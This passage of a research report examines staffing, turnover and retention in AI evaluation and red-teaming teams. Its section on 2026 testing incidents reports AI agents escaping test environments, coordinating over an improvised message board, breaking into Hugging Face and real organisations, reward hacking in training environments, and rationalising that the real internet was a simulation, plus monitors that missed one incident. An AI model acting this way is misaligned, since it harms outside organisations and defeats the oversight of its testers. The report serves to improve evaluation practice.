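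Changing either access or staffing while keeping the other the same would give stronger evidence of which one limits testers more. METR's work at Anthropic comes close to this, because six people there now have much wider access than outside testers usually get. Access was probably the tighter limit if they can examine far more than six METR employees could before, while staffing probably was if their list of things they had no time to examine keeps growing.

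Testing models earlier would also change the workload. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or a company's internal tests. Testing during training would remove the pressure of a launch date, but teams would need to keep people available for months at a time, and small teams would run out of people sooner.

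### What testers and experts have not learned

Deng and colleagues found that in more than 120 of the 161 studies, even people whose job was responsible AI often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Some of these studies describe how this leads to wrong results. In a 2020 study, data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and explained away a model's suspicious behaviour. In a 2023 study, many participants ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

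Both cases are close to false negatives, and they happened even though someone was employed to do the check. They involved tools for fairness and for explaining a model's decisions, so they don't show how often untrained staff misread a test for dangerous abilities. But an agent's transcript is at least as easy to misread as a chart, and a tester who wants a model to pass could make the same mistake.

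Technical staff and subject experts tend to have different gaps in their knowledge. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), an essay that presents no new data, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues suggest that employees who red-team their own company's models probably understand the technology but may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics. An engineer at a Chinese company told Ren and colleagues that the psychologists advising on its AI therapy product did not know how generative AI worked. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when an AI sent them.

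An evaluator can pair an engineer with an expert, as UK AISI does when it builds tests, but the two have to understand each other. According to Deng and colleagues, engineers in many studies had no training in explaining their results to managers and compliance staff, and people with backgrounds in ethics or law struggled to give engineers usable instructions. Someone who can do both is valuable to a testing team but easy to overlook, because the skill rarely appears in a job title.

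One researcher told Ren and colleagues that in-house red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws suggested by the training, and become less creative. Outsiders would not have that habit, but they would need longer to learn the system.

Some teams have little experience of any kind. More than half of Ren and colleagues' participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and their average age was 26. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Beginners sometimes find flaws that experts miss, but a team of interns has nobody to learn from, and much of what it learns will be lost when the internships end.

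### Whether testing helps a career

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, said that rigid promotion structures in the British public sector can frustrate staff, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He gave no example, and he is only one of many people who have worked at the institute. The institute's pay levels are clear, but staff may still have no quick way to reach the next one.

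Wallich also said that well-meant practices such as hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels can make unusual technical talent harder to recognise. He thought the institute had dealt with some of these problems in recruitment, where it had won more flexibility to hire specialists quickly. If promotion panels work similarly, they might undervalue a tester who is exceptionally good at elicitation but average at everything else.

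The evidence from companies is mostly about people who do ethics or fairness work. Ren and colleagues cite research in which staff volunteered for this work and it rarely advanced their careers. In one of these studies, coworkers treated it as a low-status chore and often left it to women and other underrepresented staff. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 studies mentioned companies prioritizing other AI development over responsible AI. These findings probably overstate the problem for full-time evaluators at METR or on a leading company's red team, because they are in a better position than people who review fairness on top of another job.

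Specialists may still find it hard to prove their worth. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that people notice red-teaming only when something goes wrong. Engineers can cite the products they launch in a promotion review, but a tester who delays a launch may have annoyed the people who write the review. An engineer who red-teamed a fashion app in China described a running joke that her team and the product director were always on opposite sides.

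Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed about their career prospects. One saw no promotion or career path, and said the way to grow was to learn a new skill and leave. Another stayed because of the chances to advance, and had been asked about interviewing for a second-tier post. Zhang and colleagues do not identify either participant as a red-teamer. A workshop participant said the few options for progress were mostly in managing people. Gillespie and colleagues expect outsourced workers to have few or no routes to a better job.

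None of this research compares how fast testers and other staff get promoted. A large AI company could use its own records to compare how long evaluators, researchers and product engineers hired at the same grade in the same year waited for their next promotion. If testers have to leave testing to advance, a team would tend to lose them after a few years, when they have become good at the job. In the auditor studies, departures at that stage did the most harm.

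### Mental strain

Testers who look for hate speech, sexual content or incitement to violence have to imagine an abuser, write what that person would write, and read what the model produces. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors used language, then shared this with the team. Participants described poorer sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some described moral injury, distress at having acted against their own values. The better people were at getting a model to produce something harmful, the worse they could feel about themselves. If that is common, the testers a team most needs may also be under the most strain.

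Survey respondents reported milder strain than interviewees did. Across all 67 respondents, sleep quality averaged 3.5 out of 5, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week on the material tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked on it for longer without a break (0.43). Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, while about 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours. The survey included only nine red-teamers, too few to compare their sleep with that of moderators. Moral injury was also among the three challenges that workshop participants were least inclined to accept as accurate, but only one participant identified as an AI tester.

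*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming carries a distinct risk because testers help to create the harmful material instead of only looking at it. It supports this with research on people other than testers. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated woman showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans with similar exposure to violence.

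Killing in war is only distantly comparable to typing prompts, and the virtual-reality study measured stress during the task, but that stress may fade soon afterwards. Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on Zhang and colleagues' study and press accounts for evidence about red-teamers themselves. They acknowledge that Anthropic's red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research worked on Pendse and colleagues' paper, Zhang and colleagues' study and Gillespie and colleagues' essay, so the three do not independently confirm one another.

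Pendse and colleagues' recommendations come from other professions too. Actors use routines to leave a character behind, and they talk over how a role felt. Red teams could do the same after a session. Managers could give each tester a variety of projects, as some researchers recommend for social workers. Current or former red-teamers could work part-time as contacts for colleagues in distress, and an association across companies could bargain for debriefing time and health insurance for contractors. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on AI red teams. Varied assignments look the most useful for skill continuity, because they would teach more people how each test works. But a team with one specialist in each area couldn't easily rotate its specialists.

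Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they had access to professional help, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 48 of all 67 respondents. Some of those who hadn't may not have needed it, but Gillespie and colleagues warn against assuming this, because stigma or fear of losing their jobs can also keep people away. One interviewee said that the wellbeing sessions were not for contract staff.

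The clearest account of strain causing departures comes from a woman on an e-commerce company's red team in China. She told Ren and colleagues that the testers who checked AI-generated pornography had once been mostly men. Men who objected moved to other work or left, including the senior colleague who had introduced her to the job. Managers gradually replaced them with women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This kept the posts filled, but the company lost the men's experience and did nothing about the cause. This is one person's description of one team and may not be typical, even in China.

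Content moderation is a comparable job that has been studied more, although moderators usually see more harmful material than testers do and don't have to provoke it. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which more frequent exposure was associated with more distress. They write that "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress. "Only" is an odd word for such a high figure, so the figure needs checking against the original survey.

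Little of this applies to engineers who read transcripts of coding tasks, where boredom is probably a bigger problem than horror. But grading disturbing content for a long time may affect people's grading as well as their wellbeing. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. A grader who has seen thousands of violent answers might pass one that a newcomer would mark as unsafe. A team could check for this by having a newer colleague grade a sample of the same answers.

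## What the 2026 testing incidents reveal about staffing

Complaints about workload can't show whether an overworked team misses problems that a larger team would catch. In summer 2026, three organisations published accounts of what had gone wrong in or around their tests. At OpenAI, AI agents in a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At Anthropic, models broke into real organisations during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. At METR, an attacker stole a key that gave access to AI models. None of the three names a staff shortage as a cause, though Anthropic comes close.

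| | OpenAI | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign or fault | 26 May | January | March |
| When staff understood it | 20 July | July, or August for the January case | About three weeks later |
| Who could have caught it | Incident responders and their leaders | Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular | METR |
| Causes named | Unknown software flaws, impossible tasks, very persistent models | A misunderstanding with the contractor, and models that reasoned badly and acted recklessly | An insecure app and gaps in monitoring |
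| Staffing response | Clearer ownership and staff on call at all hours | About 150 engineers moved, but before anyone found the fault | A security lead hired and an engineer planned |

### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes three occasions on which staff saw part of the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 26 May an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board that agents had improvised. On 27 June an alert led on-call staff to a hacking test in which agents were again using a message board, and the staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders investigating the failure of an internal service found that someone had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The break-in began four days later. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on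 20 July, eight weeks after staff noticed the first sign.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The two failures have different remedies. More staff might help a company notice warnings, but the on-call staff on 27 June had noticed, and had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. About a week later, according to OpenAI, the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. What the on-call staff knew had not reached those leaders, which can happen even when nobody resigns.

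The dates do not settle whether thin weekend cover delayed the discovery of the problem. 27 June was a Saturday and 5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, but the alert that exposed the problem came on 19 July, also a Sunday, and staff connected it to Hugging Face within a day. Hugging Face had by then announced that it had been attacked, which made the connection easier to see.

A lack of training is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI writes that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. A good security responder might notice a test's heavy network traffic without realising how serious it is that agents meant to be isolated have started to cooperate. OpenAI does not describe the on-call staff's training or workload, so overload could also have made them reluctant to stop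 a test.

OpenAI's remedies mostly set out who makes decisions. It plans to specify which teams must join an incident response and who can stop a test. Its monitors now page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

These duties will make turnover more disruptive. If three specialists take turns being on call for a week, each is on call every third week. If one leaves, the other two are on call every other week until the team finds and trains a replacement. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers, which would help, but someone would still have to decide whether it is safe to restart them.

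### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

An independent investigation might have shown whether staffing contributed, but OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded its response process and planned remedies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. Before the report came out, METR had described what an independent investigation of such an incident could cover. The questions listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* concern models, safeguards and training. An investigator could also ask how many alerts each responder was handling and how long each had been in the job.

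The investigation is an example of a small team working under time pressure. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of tokens long. To read them all, each person would have had to get through more than 70 a day. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

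The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI. Automation therefore let three people do a job that would otherwise have needed a much larger team, but it made the work somewhat less reliable.

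OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. The same three people reached a better understanding with the extra time, although they also received more transcripts and could send more requests to the model. Evaluators who get only two days cannot know what they would have changed with more time.

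### A fault that two companies could have caught

The tests that went wrong at Anthropic came from Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither company knew about it until Anthropic began reviewing old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April.

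Even this review was incomplete. Anthropic reported in September that it had found a fourth incident, from January, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Preparing for an outside review can apparently improve a company's own checks.

The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since Anthropic started looking only because of what had happened at a competitor.

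Anthropic had the means to find the three incidents, but apparently had not given anyone the job of looking for them. Its July review covered 141,006 runs, and once it started searching with AI agents, it found the incidents by the next day. Hiring more transcript readers would not have solved the problem. At the 20 transcripts a day assumed in the earlier example, one person would need about 32 years to read that many, and a team of 15 would need more than two.

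Testing whether the machines could reach the internet before each evaluation began would have taken little effort and could have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic lists this check along with live monitoring and closer review of transcripts and network logs, and says that measures by both Anthropic and Irregular could have helped. When two organisations can each do a check, each may assume that the other has done it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which at least makes one organisation responsible for the check. Irregular is conducting its own investigation.

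Human reviewers still matter when monitoring is automated. Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a type that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation.

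Anthropic's account of the causes has also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had constrained it. The first report after an incident is therefore weak evidence about causes, including staffing. METR has an agreement to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees, but had listed no report on these incidents by late October.

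### What 150 reassigned engineers did not find

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began moving staff to security work in early April because it thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Roughly 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as a step the company took after the incidents, but the April start doesn't fit that account.

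This is more than four times METR's entire staff in August, but the engineers did not find the open internet connection. Anthropic says the work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Even excellent engineers could have failed to find a fault in a place nobody had asked them to examine. A company can reassign people quickly, but it also needs someone who knows the testing arrangements well enough to tell them where to look.

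Anthropic comes closest to admitting a shortage when it describes a different task, checking the environments in which it trains its models. Some environments let a model earn rewards by cheating, and others contain tasks it can't complete honestly. Software flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to decide what to do about each. Anthropic says the system was "under strain" by spring 2026 because the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. That is understaffing as defined here, even if every reviewing post was filled.

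Anthropic responded mainly by cutting the workload. It froze changes to these environments for about a month in April, rebuilt the review process, and asked the people who had built the environments to test and fix them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic does not say why, but they might have been tired or might not have known the environments well. It now expects reviewers to work more closely with the people who built the environments.

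The link between these reviews and the break-ins is uncertain. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, and the model then attacked simulated companies. Its ordinary models misbehaved less in the same simulations. But in September Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause for one of the main faults, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. If the environments were directly teaching this tendency, one would expect it to increase during training, but it did not. Better-staffed reviews might have made the models less reckless, but nobody has shown that they would have prevented these incidents.

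### Several developers and one contractor

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the summer's reports as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. It also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

Relying on one contractor for tests is a form of key-person dependence between organisations, because the developer may have nobody who understands how the tests work. If the contractor loses that knowledge, or never explains an important setting, all its customers have the same gap. They may not know they share it, because companies rarely tell competitors who builds their tests.

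Sharing a contractor makes a year with a serious mistake less likely, but each mistake affects more developers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each contractor has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in a year, and that a mistake affects all its customers. If three developers use separate contractors, there is a 27% chance that at least one developer is affected, but only a 0.1% chance that all three are. If they share one contractor, both chances are 10%. The contractor can also fix a mistake for all three at once, if someone finds it.

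Developers have good reasons to use a specialist. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone, and few people can build them. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner, but this doesn't show that the partner was unusually careless. It may have built a large share of the tests, and a single misunderstanding could have affected all of them. The partner also doesn't explain every incident that summer. OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment, and UK AISI reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model in a test the institute ran itself.

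The incidents also affected evaluators who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them. It now asks testers to check the test environment before every evaluation, let the model try to escape from it under close supervision, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs continuously. These checks are sensible, but they take staff time, and some testers told Axios that they already had only days with a model. A small evaluator may have to run fewer tests to do the checks properly.

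### METR's stolen key

METR, which investigates other organisations' incidents, reports two security incidents of its own in a security notice (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher put an insecure app on a personal server. An attacker used the app to steal a key to publicly available AI models, and over three weeks spent about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. In May, hackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR learned of the campaign from a tip-off, and an independent researcher found a flaw that could have exposed confidential test data. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case.

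METR gives three reasons for not noticing the stolen key sooner. Its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages from large tests, its dashboard did not show everyone the relevant data, and there was no bill or spending limit to alert them. METR does not list limited staff as a reason, but it later hired a security lead, bought more help from a security consultancy and planned to hire a full-time security engineer.

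METR may have had too few security staff. A specialist might well have set up usage alerts earlier, and in an organisation of about 35 people, researchers probably do some of their own security work. But the hiring alone does not show a shortage, because an organisation may hire after a scare even if its staffing had been reasonable for the risks it knew about. METR was also facing attackers who used AI agents to look for weaknesses, so it might have needed more security staff in May than a year earlier even if nothing had gone wrong.

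## Retention and continuity measures, and what is known about their effect

METR hired a security lead after someone stole its key. An employer that wants to act before something goes wrong can try to keep its people, replace them faster, preserve what they know, or arrange the work so that it needs fewer of them. AI evaluators and developers do all four to some extent but have published almost nothing on whether these measures work, so most of the figures on their effect come from air traffic control, nuclear inspection and government cyber security.

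### Keeping people

| Measure | Who uses it | How it could keep people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical allowance | UK AISI | Raises specialists' pay far above their civil service base | £25,150 to £70,395 a year per person |
| Shares | AI developers | Employees usually receive them in stages and lose the rest if they leave | Depends on the company's value |
| Benefits | METR | 21 weeks' parental leave, unlimited holiday, fertility benefits, free lunch and dinner | No published figure |
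| Senior technical grade | UK AISI | Lets a specialist earn more than a team leader without managing anyone | £10,000 to £20,000 a year above a team leader's salary |
| Rotation away from distressing material | Proposed for red teams | Limits each person's exposure | More people have to learn each test |
| Psychological support | Employers of red-teamers and content moderators | Helps people cope with the material | Counsellors' fees and staff time |

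No employer appears to have published an evaluation of any of these measures among AI testers. Pendse and colleagues adapted their proposals for rotation and support from other professions, including therapy and conflict photography. A company with several red teams could cheaply test paid debriefing time by giving it to half the teams six months before the rest, then comparing sleep and sick leave between the two groups. Departures would be too few to compare.

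Under an agreement that took effect in April 2025, the FAA offers a retention payment to certified air traffic controllers who can already retire but are under the compulsory retirement age of 56. They receive 20% of their basic pay for each further year they work, according to the Department of Transportation. NATCA's *Time Limited Award and Incentive Package MOU* (2025), the text agreed with the controllers' union, requires them to sign a service agreement first.

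In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA reports that almost 400 controllers and supervisors accepted a retention bonus in fiscal 2025, at a cost of about $12.3 million, or roughly $31,000 each. The FAA credits the bonus with retaining all of them, including those who would have stayed anyway. In recent years, only 24% of controllers have retired in their first year of eligibility. If that rate applied to everyone eligible, then even if the bonus had prevented every retirement, about 304 of the 400 would have stayed without it, and it would have kept only 96 people, at about $128,000 each. If the bonus had only cut the retirement rate from 24% to 18%, it would have kept about 29 people, at about $420,000 each.

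Even the higher price might be worth paying, because a new controller takes two to three years to train, but it is unclear whether the bonus had any effect. Retirements in fiscal 2025 were slightly above the FAA's forecast. This is a weak test, because the agreement began seven months into the fiscal year, when many of that year's retirees had probably already decided to leave. A better test would compare the share of eligible controllers who retire in 2026 with the share in the years before the bonus.

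The payment also addresses only a small part of the problem. Of the 1,711 people the FAA expects to lose in fiscal 2026, 215 will retire and 951 will be trainees who drop out or fail. An AI evaluator should find out who is leaving before it decides whom to pay.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays a bonus to its resident inspectors, who are stationed at nuclear plants. According to a USAJOBS notice, the bonus is 15% of adjusted basic pay and was approved in December 2023. A year later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) judged the agency effective at keeping staff with critical skills, based on surveys of employees, inspectors and people who were leaving. The bonus is only one of several measures that may have helped, since FEDweek also lists the agency's system of salary rises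 and flexible hours among its notable retention measures.

By mid-2025, NRC officials expected about 10.8% of staff to leave that fiscal year, more than in previous years. In September the agency was still having trouble filling inspector posts. The federal government was cutting its workforce at the time, so neither fact shows that the bonus failed. The bonus covers inspectors as a group, so there may also be no similar inspectors who don't receive it to use as a comparison.

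The NRC plans to keep checking whether it can recruit and retain inspectors, and its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) specifies what data staff should collect. An AI evaluator could likewise decide what data to collect before it introduces a bonus, when it has no interest yet in making the bonus look good.

Poor records can make a retention bonus impossible to evaluate. CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency (a different body from CAISI), spent more than $138 million on retention incentives between 2020 and 2024. According to MeriTalk, eligible employees received a 10% group incentive, or 20% to 25% if they had unique skills. Smalley reports in *DHS inspector general* that some people who received $21,000 to $25,000 a year lacked critical skills, and that the personnel office had kept no records of who was paid what. Without those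 records, auditors could hardly have calculated how much of the money went to the wrong people, though MeriTalk claims that most of it did.

CISA staff told Geller that the audit lacked context and could give the administration an excuse to end a programme they considered vital (*CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives*). They may be right that the payments kept people from leaving, even though the agency ran the scheme badly. Without a list of recipients, nobody can check whether those who were paid left less often than their colleagues.

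An AI evaluator can calculate in advance how many departures a retention bonus must prevent to pay for itself. In the earlier example of a 20-person team, five people left each year, and each departure lost the team about 0.68 of a person-year of work, worth about $310,000 at IFP's full cost of $454,000 per person. If salaries average $250,000, a 15% bonus for everyone costs $750,000 a year and must prevent about 2.4 of the five departures to break even. Paying the bonus to only five specialists costs $187,500, but only 1.25 of them would normally leave in a year, so it still has to prevent about half of those departures. Targeting saves money only if the chosen people are harder to replace than average or if the bonus is more likely to persuade them to stay.

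### When keeping people has a cost

The federal government employs almost all American air traffic controllers, so a controller who postpones retirement by a year adds a year of work to the whole system. An AI tester who stays for a bonus may only have turned down a job at another evaluator, in which case the bonus would not add to the field's total staff. If METR, the government institutes and the consultancies all raise pay by the same amount, each could end up with much the same staff and a larger wage bill. Higher pay could still attract engineers from outside the field, but they would need time to learn the work.

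Evaluators who hold shares in the company whose models they test have a financial reason to hope a model passes if a bad result would delay its release and lower the share price. A cash bonus for staying until a test is finished would avoid this conflict, although a developer's internal testers would probably want the same shares as their colleagues. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, notes that stock options and similar interests can also create conflicts for experts who join a government agency, and that few will want to sell them for a short appointment.

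Long service may also make people less independent. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. In September 2025 it raised the limit from seven years to ten because it couldn't fill the posts, according to a memo by its secretary (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The change lets the agency keep experienced inspectors in place, but also gives them more time to grow close to the people they inspect. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) listed inconsistent guidance on inspectors' tours and their objectivity among its investigations that year.

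METR's staff at Anthropic face a similar trade-off. The longer they stay, the better they will understand the company's systems, but socializing with the people whose work they judge may make them less independent. If METR could spare the people, it could replace two of the six every few months, so that most of the group always knew the company well.

### Replacing people faster

The British civil service must normally fill jobs through open competition. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute asked the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for a quicker route because it wanted people whom AI companies were also trying to hire. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "Class Approvals". The commission agrees the type of job and how the institute will assess candidates, including technical and behavioural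 interviews. The institute can then hire a limited number of people within those conditions without asking permission for each one, but it must report every appointment.

The commission has since extended the approach to other organisations and calls the pilot successful. But it gives no figures for how long hiring took before or after, how many candidates accepted, or how well they did the job. It also says that candidates in this field expect to start work about a week after applying. This seems too fast to be typical, since METR often asks for several tests and a two-day trial. Class Approvals also can't remove the wait for security checks. According to GovInsider, Wallich said that lengthy clearance rules can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

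The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior appointments at UK AISI, reported between April and October 2025. All are temporary, with approvals lasting 24 months. They include the head of testing, the head of alignment, and the chief information security officer. If the 24 months ran from the dates in the list, the approvals for the two heads would end around April 2027.

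Some of these people may already have won permanent posts or extensions, which the commission's list doesn't show. The list also leaves out less senior staff. But short appointments lose a larger share of their time to learning the job. Under the earlier assumptions, a new hire's slow start and the help they need from a colleague take up about 4.2 months of work, which is 17.5% of a two-year appointment but less than 9% of a four-year one. A team that hires quickly in 2025 on two-year appointments could also lose many of those people around the same time in 2027.

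Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, are usually shorter still. The same list includes 12 lawyers whom British law firms lent to the competition regulator for five to eight months. Lawyers can be useful that quickly because much of the work is familiar. An AI tester who needs six months to reach full output would leave at around the time they reached it, so the host would gain little unless it gave them one narrow task. A secondee from an AI company would also expect to return there, which limits what they could credibly test.

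Hiring is slow at some American agencies. The NRC takes 148 days on average, according to FEDweek. The FAA says it has cut more than four months from controller hiring in some cases by replacing eight steps with five. For AI specialists, the Institute for Law & AI found that even expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The route that lets an outside employer share the cost excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the relevant experts.

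The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together, and call them up in a crisis, with job protection like that of military reservists. A cheaper option is to keep outside experts on retainer under "zero-hour" contracts. The institute argues that the government could not afford to employ hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries, and that people working on the newest models will have the most current skills.

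Nobody has built the reserve corps, so there is no evidence about how well it would work. The institute acknowledges that members would be busiest at their own companies during the same kind of crisis the government wanted help with. The corps would also do little for routine testing, which needs people every week. A retainer might be more useful on a small scale. An evaluator could pay former staff to answer questions about the tests they built, provided they hadn't joined a company that the evaluator tests.

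### Fellowships

Fellowships train newcomers and let employers watch them work before hiring. MATS, one of the largest in AI safety, says it received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Fellows got 12 weeks with a mentor, $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. MATS has since moved to three programmes a year. The Astra Fellowship lasts about six months, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers $8,400 a month plus up to $15,000 a month for computing, so a fellow could cost about $140,000 before rent and staff. Some previous fellows worked on elicitation or tested a model independently, which is close to the work evaluation teams need.

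Constellation reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort are in full-time AI safety jobs, including at METR, UK AISI and CAISI. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows so far. Neither figure shows how many of these people test models or how long they stay.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni is even harder to interpret. Of the 106 respondents in its table of results by cohort, about 95% were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company. These categories must overlap, and MATS's written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to "80%+". MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Also, not every job at a leading AI company is a safety job. In an earlier alumni analysis, MATS listed one person's work, "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", under AI capabilities (making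 models more powerful). MATS has advertised for an analyst to decide what to record about fellows' careers (MATS's *Impact Analyst*), so better data may follow.

The larger difficulty is that MATS accepts one applicant in 18, and the people it picks might have found safety jobs without it. Because each mentor ranks the applicants, MATS could investigate this by comparing the careers of people who just got an offer with those of people who just missed one. If the two groups did equally well, the fellowship would be selecting talented people more than developing their skills, which still helps employers but adds fewer people to the field.

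More fellows may also not relieve the most important shortage, which is of senior people to supervise newcomers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described this shortage. Employers therefore preferred candidates who needed little supervision. Some said three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people. These views are partly compatible, because a short trial is enough to reject someone but perhaps not to be sure of them. MATS has an interest in showing that employers need fellowships, but the complaint about supervision does not serve that interest, because most of its fellows need supervision.

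### Keeping knowledge when someone leaves

The FAA hires air traffic controllers two to three years before it expects to need them, so a replacement can be ready when someone retires. AI testers seldom give that much notice before they leave. Suppose a specialist who built a hacking test resigns with four weeks' notice, and her post stays empty for four months. She will never meet her replacement, so she has to hand over the test's 40 sandboxed tasks, scaffold, grader and archive of old transcripts to a colleague who already has other work.

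In the first week, the colleague installs the test on a clean machine from the shared files and written instructions, while she watches without helping. Each time he gets stuck, they have found something she never wrote down. Standard software makes this easier. Inspect, the free test framework that UK AISI publishes, runs the tasks, records each attempt and applies the scoring rules, so he doesn't have to learn a private system. He can see in the code that she limits each attempt to two hours, but not her reason, which is that models used to get stuck in a loop after that.

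The new evaluator and his more experienced colleague spend the second week on old transcripts. He marks the runs where he thinks the model cheated or the task was broken, then compares his marks with hers. He learns more from this than he would from a list of known faults, because he also sees which runs she looked at twice and dismissed.

In the third week, he runs the whole test on an old open-weight model, whose files haven't changed since she tested it. She scored 60% and he scores 48%. With ten attempts at each task, the standard error of the difference is at most 3.5 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With one attempt at each task, the standard error could be as much as 11 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. She checks his set-up and finds he left out an instruction telling the model to check its tools before starting. If she had already left,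 the team might have used his version on the next new model and reported that the model was weaker than it was.

In the last week, he adapts the scaffold to a model neither of them has tested, and she explains what she would try next and why. Knowing what to try next is the hardest part to pass on, because her choices depend on what the model does, and he will see only a few of them.

| Device | What it saves | What stays tacit |
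|---|---|---|
| Shared software | How to run the tasks, record attempts and score them | Why she chose those settings |
| Written protocol | The order of steps and the checks before a run | Which checks matter most when time is short |
| Stored transcripts | Examples of cheating, refusals and broken tasks | What made her suspicious of a run |
| Paired ownership | Much of the daily judgement, learned by working together | Habits that neither person has noticed |
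| Handover period | Answers to the questions he thinks of | Answers to the questions he doesn't think of |
| Re-running an old test | Proof that he can reproduce an old score | How to get the most from a new kind of model |

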